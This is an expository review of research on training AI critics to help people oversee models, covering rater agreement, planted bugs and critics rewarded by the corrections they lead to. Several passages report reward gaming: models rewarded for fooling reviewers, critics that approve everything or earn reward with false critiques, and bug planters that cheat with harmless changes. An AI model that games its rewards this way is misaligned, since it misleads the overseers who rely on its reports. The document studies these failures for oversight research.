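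The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP contains the problems where every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, and co-NP contains those where every "no" answer has one. Deciding whether a 3-SAT problem has a solution is in NP, because a solution is such a proof.

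If people train a model by demonstrating what to do, they have to solve the problems themselves, so the method reaches only P. If they train it by evaluating its answers, as in ordinary RLHF, they only have to recognise a solution, which reaches NP and co-NP. Critiques extend this further. The task is now to find an answer to which there is no recognisable critique:

∃A ∀C ¬R(Q, A, C)

In words, there is an answer A such that, for every possible critique C, a person who checks C does not find that it exposes a flaw in A. R is that check, which has to be quick. Problems of this form make up the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Nobody has proved that this level contains anything beyond P, though most theorists believe it does.

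In one example, a player sets twenty of the forty switches on a panel, and then an opponent sets the other twenty. The player has to keep an alarm silent whatever the opponent does. An answer is a choice of twenty settings, and a critique is one reply by the opponent that sets off the alarm. A person can quickly check a critique by setting the switches and listening. Judging the answer unaided could mean trying all 2²⁰ (1,048,576) replies. In 3-SAT, by contrast, a person could judge the answer alone by going through the clauses, so the critique only saved them some reading.

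In this analogy, the person checks one claimed flaw at a time, while the critic checks whether anything has been missed. If the critic finds no critique that works, the person concludes that none exists. That conclusion is reasonable if the critic has unlimited computing power and training has taught it to use that power to find flaws. A real critic, however, may offer no critique because it failed to find the flaw.

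The analogy's most important idealisation is that the judge computes R without error. Suppose the person at the panel mishears the alarm once in a million times, depending on the exact positions of the switches. There are more than a million possible replies, so even against a perfect answer there is about a 65% chance that at least one reply would fool them (assuming the errors are independent). A critic with unlimited computing power and a reward for winning approval would find any such reply. The judge's average accuracy is therefore a very poor guide to how they would fare against such a critic.

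The analogy also ignores the rater's time limit. The theory describes how work grows with the size of a problem, but a rater has one program and perhaps an hour, and polynomial time can be far longer than that. The theory also assumes an exact definition of a flaw, which exists for the panel but not for a climate policy. The analogy gives a good reason to think that critiques could let people supervise harder tasks, but it cannot show that human raters are accurate enough for this to work.

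### The dispute over evaluation and generation

Much of the published argument concerns a broader principle, that evaluation is easier than generation. Jan Leike, who co-wrote both of OpenAI's papers on critics, applies it in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* to a model that writes an entire code base. He says people could not reliably evaluate the result, but if another model pointed out a potential bug, checking whether it was real would be much easier than finding it. His essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) calls the principle very general and says it also holds for alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. The results of Saunders and colleagues had made him more optimistic, since their model helped people find 50% more flaws even on a task that was not hard for them.

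Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives everyday examples of tasks that are easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check. A team of engineers may need years to write the code behind a website like Instagram, but checking that the site works takes very little time. The sudoku is a convincing example because its rules cover everything that could be wrong. The website is less convincing because someone can use it for months without discovering a flaw that lets strangers read their messages.

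The principle also has clear counterexamples. Anyone can write a program that halts, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts. Discussing the principle with his audience, Leike accepted that encrypting something is much easier than breaking the encryption. He said the real question is whether the principle fails for anything we are interested in, and maintained that it holds for academic research, including alignment research.

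In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth strongly disagrees with the view that solutions are generally easy to verify, which he attributes to Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate. Wentworth expects that if he researched almost anything in his house in depth, such as his keyboard, refrigerator or flip-flops, he would find faults that make his life worse and that would have been worth paying to avoid. He did not notice them in the shop because he did not know what to look for, so the manufacturers had no reason to fix them. He expects the same problem when people delegate alignment research to AI, although he gives the delegation some chance of succeeding.

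This is a good argument against relying on unaided judgement, but a much weaker one against critics, because a critique can point out faults that buyers overlook when nobody has drawn their attention to them. A shopper who would never have thought to check how loud a refrigerator is can listen to it once someone has complained about the noise.

Some of the other examples that Wentworth gives in the discussion below his post are harder to answer. In one, he reads a biology paper about a protein's role in inflammation during skull surgery, and the paper does not contain enough information to tell whether its result is right. In another, a hundred workers each make one part of a product that fails, and none of them can tell whether their own part was to blame. Pointing at a suspected fault does not help much in these cases, because the evidence is missing. A critic could help only by supplying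 the evidence or proposing an experiment that would produce it. Choosing a refrigerator raises a different problem, since Wentworth says he does not understand his own values well enough to recognise a correct proof that one refrigerator is best for him.

Several replies to Wentworth concern what the principle means. One commenter thinks it has never been properly formalised. On this commenter's reading, Wentworth shows that it is easier to make a simple thing than to check every possible thing, whereas Christiano means that it is usually easier to check something than to make something equally complex. Another commenter explains that making can still be easier because an author can stay within what they understand, while a reviewer has to deal with whatever they are given.

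One commenter points out that reviewers can send back what they cannot follow, as good programmers do with confusing code, and adds that the dangerous cases are when the reviewer feels sure but has overlooked something. The first point suggests that judges of critiques should reject claims they cannot check and require the critic to restate them in a form they can. That would keep out many claims of flaws that don't exist, but it would also reject valid critiques that have no simpler form.

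The objection most relevant to training comes from a discussion of another of Leike's essays, *A minimal viable product for alignment*. If developers reward a model for research that looks promising to a human reviewer, they also reward it for fooling the reviewer, so evaluation is no longer the easy part. One reply in that discussion was that it is very unclear how big this problem is for alignment research. Its size may well vary between kinds of research. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* argues that some parts of alignment research seem easier to evaluate than others, which is a more modest and probably safer claim than Leike's.

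Saunders and colleagues have an argument for critiques that does not depend on the general principle. Suppose there is a common kind of security vulnerability that nobody has yet discovered. People who label programs as secure or insecure will label the vulnerable ones as secure, and a model trained on those labels will learn the same mistake. But the same people might well recognise the vulnerability if a critic explained it to them, so judgements of critiques could contain information that judgements of programs lack. The argument needs only that people can confirm a true explanation and are not too easily fooled by a false one. For security flaws, people can sometimes do both unusually well by carrying out the attack on a test copy of the program and seeing whether it succeeds.

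## How reliably people judge critiques, and why flaws were planted

Few researchers have measured directly whether people can confirm true critiques and reject false ones. Checking how often raters agree is much easier, and Saunders and colleagues did so for both critiques and answers. They generally gave 5% of tasks to ten labellers each to compare their rankings. Labellers agreed on about 75% of comparisons in both cases.

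That result is weaker evidence against critiques than it looks. Labellers ranked only the critiques they had already marked as helpful, so most of the obviously false ones would have been excluded. A person may need to know the whole answer to decide which of two helpful critiques matters more, as the previous section explained. The 75% figure is therefore a poor measure of whether people can spot a false flaw. The summaries were also easy to assess without help, so a critique could not make the task much easier.

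### What agreement measures

Suppose two raters each pick the better critique with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

This equals 0.75 when p is about 0.85. On these assumptions, labellers who agree three times in four are right about 85% of the time, which would be a respectable training signal. (The equation also holds at p = 0.15, because two raters who are usually wrong agree just as often as two who are usually right.)

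Without assuming independence, we can still draw a weaker conclusion, which is an upper limit on the raters' average accuracy. Whenever two raters disagree about which critique is better, one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 25% of pairs, their average error rate is at least 12.5%, so their average accuracy is at most 87.5%. Their agreement rate doesn't set a minimum accuracy, because raters who agree can both be wrong.

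Accuracy could easily be lower than 85%. Suppose half the pairs are so clear that everyone gets them right, and the other half are so hard that everyone guesses. Two raters then agree on all the clear pairs and half the hard ones, or 75% overall, but each rater is also right only 75% of the time. Or suppose that in one pair out of ten, a confident tone leads every rater to prefer the wrong critique. If raters are right about 83% of the other pairs and err independently there, they still agree on about 75% of all pairs and are right on only about 75%.

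Errors that most raters share do more damage in training than independent ones, which a reward model trained on many comparisons can largely average out. If nearly all raters prefer confident critiques, the reward model will learn that preference, and the critic will learn to write confidently.

### Agreement among specialists

Raw agreement can also be high simply because nearly every critique gets the same mark. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Human reviewers wrote some of the criticisms and language models wrote the rest. For 908 of the criticisms, a second scientist gave an independent rating, and the two scientists agreed on whether the criticism was correct 85.8% of the time.

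That sounds impressive, but Cohen's kappa, a measure that allows for chance, was only 0.28:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 if raters agree only as often as they would by chance, and 1 if they always agree. Here the two figures imply a chance agreement of about 80%, which is what two raters would reach if each marked 89% of criticisms as correct at random. If both scientists marked criticisms incorrect equally often, the figures also imply that when one called a criticism incorrect, the other did so only about 36% of the time.

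Kim and colleagues consider kappa misleading when the marks are this lopsided, so they prefer another statistic, Gwet's AC1, which comes to 0.82. AC1 is a fair way to describe how well scientists agree about the average criticism. It is less reassuring for training a critic, because the reward has to penalise false flaws, and the scientists often disagreed about which criticisms were false. They also agreed only 59.9% of the time on whether a correct criticism was significant, marginally significant or not significant.

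Other specialists have done no better. In a pilot for *CLAIMCHECK* (2025), five AI researchers judged whether weaknesses that reviewers had reported in five papers were valid. Their agreement was about 0.18 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 again means chance level and 1 means perfect agreement. For *Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (2026), four specialists in software modelling checked 428 problems that language models claimed to have found in class diagrams, which show the concepts in a piece of software and how they relate. Two specialists labelled each problem valid, invalid or uncertain, and they agreed 65% of the time. False flaws were common, and even the most precise model's claims were valid only 63.7% of the time.

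Some of this disagreement is probably about standards. Two scientists may understand a paper equally well and still differ on whether an exaggerated complaint counts as correct. The reason for the disagreement makes little difference to a reward model, because the training labels are inconsistent either way.

### What a known bug changes

McAleese and colleagues measured how often the contractors who rated CriticGPT's critiques agreed with each other. They took every pair of critiques that two contractors had both rated and checked whether both preferred the same one, breaking ties at random. On low-rated code from ordinary ChatGPT training data, contractors often disagreed. They agreed significantly more often on code with planted bugs, where they also had a description of the bug.

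These sets differed in more than the description. The planted bugs were also more clear-cut than whatever had earned the ordinary code its low ratings, and this alone might have made the critiques easier to compare. Still, a description gives both contractors the same fact to compare critiques against, and that probably had some effect.

On the planted bugs, contractors agreed more about whether a critique named the known bug than about whether it was comprehensive, contained a nitpick or contained a false flaw. The researchers measured agreement on these rating-form questions with Krippendorff's alpha and agreement on preferences with plain agreement rates, so the two sets of results can't be compared directly.

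A rater can tell whether a critique names a known bug by comparing it with a description of the bug, and hardly has to judge the program itself. People seem to do this very reliably. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a person and a language model each checked 100 reviews of flawed claims against descriptions of the flaws. They agreed on whether the review had identified the flaw in 95 cases (kappa = 0.90). All 100 reviews raised some concern, but according to the person, 56 missed the actual flaw. A reader without the description would have had to work out which concerns were justified.

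A description of one bug does not do much to help contractors check a critic's other claims, such as a false warning about a library. This may be why contractors agreed less about false flaws even on code where they knew of a real one.

### How contractors planted bugs

McAleese and colleagues call the procedure tampering. It works as follows:

1. A contractor receives a programming question and ChatGPT's answer to it.
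2. They edit the program to introduce a subtle bug. In the example from the previous section, the original program made each of the n lists separately, and the contractor replaced this with an expression that repeats a single list.
3. They write an explanation of the bug, as if they had caught it while reviewing someone else's code.
4. They run a critic on the altered program three times and check that it misses the bug at least once. If it finds the bug too easily, they plant a trickier one.
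5. They rank four critiques of the altered program. Three come from models, and the fourth is the contractor's own explanation. They also mark, for each planted bug, whether each critique names it.

The check in step 4 is quite lenient. If the critic finds a bug with probability c each time, it misses the bug at least once in three attempts with probability 1 − c³. A bug that the critic finds half the time passes in 87.5% of cases, and one that it finds 90% of the time still passes in 27%. The researchers also did not enforce the rule strictly, but they report that the bugs became noticeably subtler for critics and for the research team. They updated the critic twice while collecting the data, so some later bugs had to get past an early version of CriticGPT.

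They also tested whether the edits left an obvious trace by training discriminators to tell altered programs from unaltered ones. Discriminators are models that classify a program as flawed or not without explaining why. Small discriminators did poorly, which suggests that the planted bugs could not be detected from superficial signs.

Saunders and colleagues had used a similar method in 2022, but only to test people, not to train the critic on comparisons. They asked labellers to write misleading summaries, each with a serious flaw that readers would take a long time to notice, and to record a critique of that flaw. The researchers could then check whether other labellers found it.

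The person who wrote each misleading summary also judged the critiques that other labellers submitted for it. These writers judged 73% of the critiques valid when labellers had worked alone, and 71% when labellers had seen suggestions from a model. Labellers could leave out any critique they doubted, so if these judgements were right, more than a quarter of the critiques that people endorsed were false or worthless. The writers may have been too strict, since they were judging complaints about a text they had written around a different flaw.

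### The reasons for planting

McAleese and colleagues were looking for a method that would work on long, open-ended tasks where nobody has a reliable measure of success. They could have collected critiques of unmodified answers only, which would have been simpler. They give four reasons against it:

- Style affects which critiques contractors prefer, so preference rates may overstate how good a critic is.
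- Contractors may struggle to check critiques that make obscure claims.
- Contractors may struggle to notice important problems that a critique has missed.
- Many answers have no severe problem, so critiques of them are less useful for training.

Planting flaws addresses the worry about missed problems well, because a contractor who put a serious bug into the program knows at once whether a critique has left it out. It also guarantees that there is a severe bug to find, and gives contractors a reason other than style to prefer one critique over another.

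Planting a bug helps much less with obscure claims. If a claim concerns the planted bug, the contractor can check it against their own explanation of that bug. For a claim about anything else in the program, they have only their knowledge of Python and whatever they can look up.

### Critics trained without planted bugs

To find out how much the planted bugs contributed, McAleese and colleagues also trained critics only on comparisons of critiques of unmodified code. These critics did far worse on both planted and naturally occurring bugs. The researchers suspect that contractors' lower agreement on unmodified code led to a worse reward model, and therefore a worse critic.

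GPT-4 imitated the human ratings in this evaluation, and the researchers did not later collect real ones for these critics. A large difference would probably have appeared in human ratings too, because someone had written a description of each bug in both sets, and GPT-4 could fairly easily compare the critique with the description.

The researchers' explanation is less convincing than the result. Without the planted bugs, the critics lost most of their training data, including every critique written by a person. They also lost the programs that were certain to contain a serious bug. Any of these losses could have made the critics worse, even if contractors had agreed perfectly. A better test would have kept the altered programs but hidden the bug descriptions from the people who ranked the critiques.

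Planting also introduced a bias, because contractors typically rated their own critiques higher than independent raters did, although they occasionally admitted that a model's critique was more helpful or more comprehensive. For the published evaluations, the researchers made sure that nobody rated their own work. In the training data, however, the contractor who wrote the fourth critique always ranked it too.

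If contractors ranked their own critiques too highly, the reward model may have learned to favour critiques that were short or otherwise resembled the contractors' writing, regardless of how many real problems those critiques identified. On altered programs, human critiques averaged 126 tokens and model critiques 310. The researchers do not report whether the reward model learned such a preference.

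### How well experts judge without the key

The CriticGPT results show that people can judge critiques consistently, and probably quite well, when they already know some of the flaws. Testing how well they judge without that knowledge requires a set of arguments about answers where someone else has established which arguments are right.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, built such a set from about 650 solutions to programming problems. GPT-4 had planted a subtle bug in half of them, and the problems' own tests had confirmed that these programs failed. Two programmers independently judged each solution. They had to back up a negative verdict with a test case that the program would fail. They then read an argument that the program was correct and another that it was not, both written by GPT-4, and explained what was wrong with each. The dataset comes with these expert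 baselines:

| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Decide whether the program solves the problem | 98.4% |
| Decide whether an argument gives the right verdict on the program | 92.2% |
| Identify the fault in an argument with the wrong verdict | 59.6% |
| Identify the fault in an argument with the right verdict but bad reasoning | 26.4% |

On these figures, experts judged programs slightly more accurately than arguments about programs, whereas the case for critics depends on the opposite. The six-point difference is weak evidence, because the two tasks used different mixes of items and experts read the arguments only after judging the program. The programs were also short enough for an expert to assess unaided, so a critique could add little.

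The last row matters more for training critics. A critique can correctly claim that a program is broken but blame the wrong line. Annotators found faults of this kind in 323 of the 648 GPT-4 arguments that reached the right verdict. But when one expert described the fault in such an argument, a second expert's description usually did not match.

The 26.4% can't be read simply as an error rate, because a language model decided whether two descriptions matched, and two experts can be right about different faults in the same argument. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that the task may be ambiguous. But when they looked through typical failures, they found that annotators and models had often missed subtle errors in arguments that ended with the right verdict. A rater who knows that a program fails may still accept a wrong explanation of why. With a description of the planted bug, they could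 see immediately that the critique was about something else.

*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) uses an answer key instead of human judgements of critiques. Experts mark the errors in a mathematical proof, and a language model compares a critic's claims with the experts' list. A claimed error counts as correct only if it matches one on the list, and the same comparison supplies the reward for training the critic. The critic isn't penalized for objecting to steps that follow a fatal error, presumably because those steps may depend on the error.

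This requires a nearly complete key, because the critic otherwise loses reward for finding real errors that the experts overlooked. A contractor who plants one bug in a program does not provide a complete key, because ChatGPT may have made other mistakes in the same program.

Complete keys take a lot of work to make. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), 52 annotators, most of them with graduate degrees in mathematics or related fields, marked each step of proofs written by language models. Each proof went through one round of marking and three rounds of review. Marking took 90 minutes on average, and each review took 63. At those averages, one proof took 90 + 3 × 63 = 279 minutes, or more than four and a half hours.

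These times also help show whether critiques save effort. Reviewers started with someone else's step-by-step marks, which are much like a detailed critique, and still needed 70% as long as the person who made them. But the reviewers also had to settle disagreements and confirm the steps marked as correct, which is far more work than checking a single claimed error.

### Planted and natural flaws

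The planted bugs that McAleese and colleagues used to test critics were more severe on average than the natural ones and harder for people to catch. Contractors who reviewed programs without help wrote comprehensive critiques more often when the bug was natural.

That is partly because of how the researchers collected the natural bugs. A bug entered this set only if a rater had already noticed it and described it clearly. Neither set includes the bugs that ChatGPT makes and raters overlook, which are the main reason for wanting a critic. Planted bugs can partly stand in for these, since contractors tried to make them hard to find. But a bug that a person hid on purpose may look quite different from one that arose because a model misunderstood the question.

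The researchers call this difference a key limitation, although CriticGPT's results on natural bugs show that its training carried over to some extent.

*World Models in Words* (2026) reports a similar gap. The researchers trained a model to prefer physically valid explanations of images over explanations with planted errors. It chose correctly 79% of the time on new kinds of planted error, but only 71% on errors that the untrained model had made by itself. The paper's explanation is that planted errors "can be too clean", whereas natural ones may be ambiguous or extend over several steps.

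Planting errors that closely resemble a model's own may not solve this, because a skill learned on planted errors doesn't always transfer to natural ones. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) describes an attempt to teach models to correct themselves by inserting wrong steps into worked examples, including multiplication problems. The training failed, even though nearly all of 100 calculation errors collected from one model had also appeared among the inserted ones. Critics may not have the same difficulty, since correcting one's own arithmetic is a different task from criticising someone else's program.

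### Planting flaws with models

McAleese and colleagues proposed training models to plant bugs, expecting these bugs to be more like the mistakes models normally make. Several groups have since used models to plant flaws, mostly in mathematics and programming, where the results can be checked.

Recchia and colleagues asked GPT-4 to draft misleading solutions to 198 difficult science questions and gave the drafts to experts, most of whom had doctorates. The experts modified 165 of the drafts, often to make the errors subtler, and accepted the other 33 unchanged. They also had to ensure that each solution had a clear first error. Experts therefore still did much of the work of planting flaws with the models of that time.

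*FormalRx* (2026) uses models both to plant flaws and to check them. It starts with mathematical statements in ordinary language, each paired with a correct translation into a formal language that a computer can check. Claude Sonnet 4 altered the translations so that they no longer matched the statements, and recorded each error's type and location with an explanation. This turned 17,000 correct pairs into 70,000 candidates. About 56,000 of these still compiled, and a second model accepted and labelled 52,521 of them. This acceptance rate of about 94% has the same weakness as agreement between human raters, because the two models may share mistaken ideas about what counts as an error.

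Some researchers train the planter and the critic against each other. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), the planter alters a correct step of reasoning and tries to get the critic to accept the result, while the critic learns to detect the alterations. As the critic improves, the planter has to plant subtler errors. But a planter rewarded for going unnoticed can easily cheat by making a change that isn't an error.

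*SPC* (2025) has a check that prevents this. A language model repeatedly completes the solution from the original step and from the altered one. The altered step counts as an error only if the model reaches the right answer at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the altered one. This excludes harmless changes, but also real errors that the model sometimes recovers from. The check also requires a checkable final answer, which open-ended tasks don't have.

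### Planting flaws in work that nobody understands

A person can plant a flaw without being able to do the task, or even to judge the whole answer. They only need to know that one change makes the answer worse. Someone who could not write a climate simulation could still change its conversion from Celsius to Kelvin and be sure that the new version was wrong.

Someone who plants a flaw in a conversion can be sure it is a flaw because they know what the conversion should be. If they changed a line they did not understand, they might do no harm, or even remove a bug by accident. For some programs, tests can settle whether a change introduced a flaw. A trusted original can also settle it, because any change to the meaning of a correct statement has to be justified. When neither exists, the person planting the flaw has to understand at least the part they change.

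A model could plant flaws in the parts that people don't understand and record what it did. A person checking this record would have more evidence than someone judging an ordinary critique, because they could compare the versions before and after the change. They would still have to decide whether the change made the work worse. If they couldn't, they would be relying on the model's claim that it did, and training a critic on that claim would no longer be meaningful human supervision.

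Experts may not be able to supply a reliable answer key either. Recchia and colleagues selected 319 medical questions, chosen to be hard for GPT-4, and asked two clinicians to answer each one with internet access. On 97 of the questions, neither clinician gave the answer in the official key. It was unclear whether the clinicians were wrong, the key was wrong, or medical practice differed between countries. The researchers had to exclude these questions from their reported results to get reliable labels, which left questions on which doctors can more easily agree.

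Planted flaws are therefore likely to be mostly local mistakes that are easy to describe, such as a wrong unit or a missing condition. A mistaken assumption that runs through a research plan is much harder to plant, and nobody can plant a kind of mistake that nobody has thought of. A critic that misses a planted unit error is clearly not good enough to review the plan, but a critic could find every such error and still overlook the assumption, particularly if, like CriticGPT, it has learned to leave out the kinds of flaw that people seldom plant.

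## Rewarding critiques by the corrections they lead to

Raters can check a critique against planted flaws, but they still have to judge its other claims themselves. Developers can also train a critic without asking people to judge its critiques. They give each critique to a model, which revises the answer, and reward the critic if the revised answer is correct. This requires a way to check answers, so most of the work uses programs with tests or mathematics problems with known solutions.

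### Running the revised program

Xie and colleagues trained a critic called CTRL in this way. They started from Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and used an unmodified copy of the same model as the generator, which writes and revises the programs. Training covered 18,820 programming problems and went as follows:

1. The generator writes a program.
2. The critic analyses the program, suggests improvements and gives a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". It sees no test results, and its instructions forbid it to supply the solution.
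3. The generator revises the program in the light of the critique.
4. The critic receives a reward of 1 if the revised program passes all the tests, and 0 otherwise.

The critic writes eight critiques of the same program, and training compares each one's reward with those of the others:

advantage = (reward − average of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight

If two of the eight revisions pass, the critiques that led to them get an advantage of about 1.7 and the other six critiques get about −0.6, so training makes the two successful critiques more probable. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the critic learns nothing from that program.

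An untrained critic's feedback seldom leads to a successful revision, so Xie and colleagues first trained the model by imitation. They ran the original programs and gave the model hints based on the results, such as an input on which the program failed. The model wrote critiques using these hints, then learned to write the same critiques without them.

The table shows the results on CodeContests, a set of difficult competition problems, after one revision. All figures are percentages of all the problems.

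| Critic | Programs that pass | Wrong programs corrected | Right programs spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88 | – | – |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| CTRL after imitation only | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
| GPT-4o | 10.67 | 4.85 | 2.06 |
| CTRL | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |

CTRL corrected about as many programs as GPT-4o, a stronger model, and did better overall because it broke fewer working programs. After five rounds of critique and revision, 16.24% of programs passed, roughly twice the original share.

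### Cautious and aggressive critics

A critic that spoils few right answers might have learned to recognise them, or it might simply approve most of what it sees. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, found that rewarding revision alone can produce the second kind. They trained critics of a small model's solutions to school mathematics problems, using three different rewards:

- 1 if the revised answer is right, and 0 otherwise;
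- the same reward, minus 1 if the original answer was already right;
- 1 for turning a wrong answer right, 0.2 for leaving a right answer right, and 0 if the revised answer is wrong.

With the first two rewards, the critics became too conservative and encouraged the model to keep its answers, including wrong ones. The third made them too aggressive, so the model corrected more mistakes but also abandoned more right answers. Under each reward, the critics got better at judging either right answers or wrong ones and worse at judging the other kind.

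The second reward could hardly have done better than the first, because it subtracts the correctness of the original answer, which is fixed before the critic writes anything.

A hypothetical example shows why the third reward creates the opposite incentive. Suppose 70% of the answers are right and the critic cannot tell which. When the critic criticises answers, the model corrects 40% of the wrong ones and spoils 30% of the right ones. When the critic approves an answer, the model leaves it unchanged.

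| Critic's policy | Average first reward | Average third reward |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| Criticise everything | 0.61 | 0.218 |
| Criticise only wrong answers | 0.82 | 0.26 |

A critic that could tell correct answers from incorrect ones would do best under either reward. But a critic that can't yet do so gains by favouring one verdict, and once it approves nearly everything, it rarely produces the criticisms it could learn from. Xi and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that these rewards are designed to encourage helpful feedback and don't account for the ability to tell good answers from bad.

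Their remedy trains the critic in two stages. In the first, the critic gets a reward only for a correct verdict on the original answer. In the second, it also gets a reward when the revised answer is right. A smaller reward for correct verdicts and a penalty for drifting from the first-stage critic preserve what it has learned.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, a model with seven billion parameters answered 45.7% correctly by itself, 53.9% with a critic trained by CTRL's method, and 58.4% with one trained by Critique-RL. The critics differed more in how often their verdicts were correct, at 71.4% for CTRL's method and 85.2% for Critique-RL. When Xi and colleagues removed the first stage of Critique-RL in tests with a smaller model, accuracy on MATH fell only from 48.6% to 47.6%, presumably because the second stage still rewarded correct verdicts.

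CTRL's results fit this account. CTRL's ability to tell passing programs from failing ones improved mostly during imitation, when the hints contained test results. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 61.2 to 68.6 in that stage and then only to 69.1 with reinforcement learning.

### True critiques and useful ones

Both methods reward a critique according to the correction the generator makes, so a false critique can earn a high reward if it leads to a good correction. Suppose a critic claims that `[[]] * n`, from the earlier example about separate lists, crashes when n is zero, and recommends creating the lists one at a time in a loop. The expression does not crash, but a generator that follows the recommendation will produce n separate lists, and the critic will earn the full reward.

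One of CTRL's critiques comes close to this. The task is to count the substrings of a string of 0s and 1s that contain at most k zeros or at most k ones. The program counts the substrings that meet each condition and adds the two totals, so it double-counts any substring that meets both. For the string "10" and k = 1, it returns 6 instead of 3.

According to the critique, the program fails to consider every substring. This is false, because the program counts too many, though a vague objection about overlap is closer to the truth. The critique's suggested fix is to go through all the substrings and count each one that meets either condition. Xie and colleagues do not print the revision, but a program written this way would count correctly, though more slowly. A person who believed the critique would look for missing substrings, find none, and perhaps wrongly conclude that the program was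 correct.

The reward may also fail to penalize the critic for reporting false flaws in good answers. If the generator ignores the criticism, the revised program still passes, and the critic gets the same reward as if it had approved the original.

Conversely, a good critique can fail because the generator cannot act on it. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) describes two critiques of a martial-arts story. A model acting as judge gave the larger critic's critique 9.00 out of 10 and the other 8.33. The larger critic's critique asked for a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, motives, climax and ending, and the small model revising the story adopted only scattered pieces. The other critique asked for local changes, such as adding a rival, and the model made most of them. A critic rewarded for revisions will learn to write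 the second kind. This is sensible if the aim is a better story, but less useful if a reader wants to know what is wrong with the present one.

A critic can earn its reward by solving the problem itself. *DeepCritic* (2025) reports that one model, told to stop at the first wrong step of a mathematical solution, often continued to the end and wrote out the correct answer. A revision based on such a critique reflects the critic's ability to do mathematics more than its ability to find errors, and a person would find the critique no easier to judge than an answer.

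### Adding a check on the critique

In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) try to exclude some of these cases. In their method, on-policy critique distillation, a small model criticises a larger model's answers, and the larger model revises them. They keep a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique passes a rubric check for relevance and usefulness as guidance. They then train the larger model to answer without a critique as it would with one. The critic does not learn from the outcome.

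They consider correctness alone insufficient because it may let through critiques that are vague, irrelevant or not responsible for the improvement, if there was one. *ReCrit* (2026) points out that a reward based on the final answer treats an answer that was right from the start the same as one that the model corrected after criticism.

Jin and colleagues' own experiments show that a correct revision can be weak evidence of a good critique. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, they counted a prompt as solved if at least one of sixteen answers satisfied it. The larger model solved 77.8% of prompts without critiques and 90.8% when it revised each answer after a critique. They then reused one critique for all sixteen answers to a prompt, choosing where possible one that had turned a right answer wrong, and the model still solved 88.0%. On difficult science questions,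 however, the same substitution eliminated the entire gain.

Part of the gain on IFEval may come from just having a second attempt. Kim and colleagues tested this on writing tasks, using a 100-point scale. Revision without any critique raised the average score by 0.97 points, and revision after a critique of some other text raised it by 0.55. Revision after their trained critic's critique of the text itself raised it by 2.78, so about a third of that improvement was available without a critic. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues found that sampling several revisions made without a critique and keeping the best seemed to work better than using a similar amount of computing power on critiques.

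Kim and colleagues also provide some evidence for judging the critique and the revision together. Rewarding a critic only for better revisions produced a gain of 2.11 points, and rewarding it only for the quality of its critiques produced 1.90. The critic that produced the 2.78-point gain was rewarded when it identified a real weakness, the model followed its advice, and that aspect of the text improved. A language model made all these judgements, however, so the method depends on a model's judgement of critiques rather than a person's.

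Jin and colleagues' training results do not separate the effect of the rubric from that of the correctness check. When both were used, average accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7%. On 121 held-out science questions, accuracy rose from 38.2% to 42.7% but fell to 39.3% by the last round of training.

### The price of a reliable check

These methods assume that someone can check answers during training, instead of assuming that people judge critiques well. This is attractive where good tests exist, because tests take few resources to run and a critic cannot get a broken program past them by being persuasive.

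But the critic learns only about flaws that the tests detect. Tests for the file-opening program from the first section might try one file inside /safedir and another in an unrelated directory. The original program would pass both tests, and so would a corrected version that rejected /safedir_old. The critic would earn no extra reward for pointing out the security flaw, although a human rater might well have rewarded that critique.

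If developers can check answers, they can also train the answering model directly on the results, though a critic may still be worthwhile. When Xi and colleagues trained the seven-billion-parameter model this way, it scored 49.8% on MATH, compared with 58.4% for the same kind of model helped by their critic. The model scored 56.5% when trained to correct itself, so much of the benefit does not require a separate critic.

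This makes a reasonable case for critics as a way to improve answers. But scalable oversight is mainly about tasks such as reviewing a research plan, where no test can show whether the revised plan is correct. People could judge the revision instead, but anyone who could do that reliably could probably have judged the original too. Jin and colleagues present their method as suited to settings where reliable labels may be unavailable, yet to apply their filter they need to know whether each revised answer is correct.

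### Whether the skill transfers

Developers might still train a critic on tasks where answers can be checked and then use it on tasks without such a check. This would work if finding flaws in a program took largely the same skill as finding flaws in a research plan, and the published results offer some support for this.

CTRL's critic learned from Qwen2.5-Coder's revisions but also helped GPT-4o, whose pass rate on CodeContests rose from 20.6% to 23.0% after one revision and 25.5% after five. On LiveCodeBench, another set of programming problems, GPT-4o did better after one critique from the untrained critic (35.4%) than after one from CTRL's (33.4%). Kim and colleagues found that critics of writing also work best with the model they trained with. In their experiments, a critic tailored to the model it was helping raised that model's score by 3.63 points, while one tailored to a smaller model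 of a different family raised it by 2.29.

The gains transfer less evenly to new subjects. Critique-RL raised the seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 80.3% to 89.7% on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems outside its training data. On TheoremQA, which includes university-level physics and finance, accuracy rose only from 19.4% to 21.4%, and a critic trained by imitation had already reached 20.5%.

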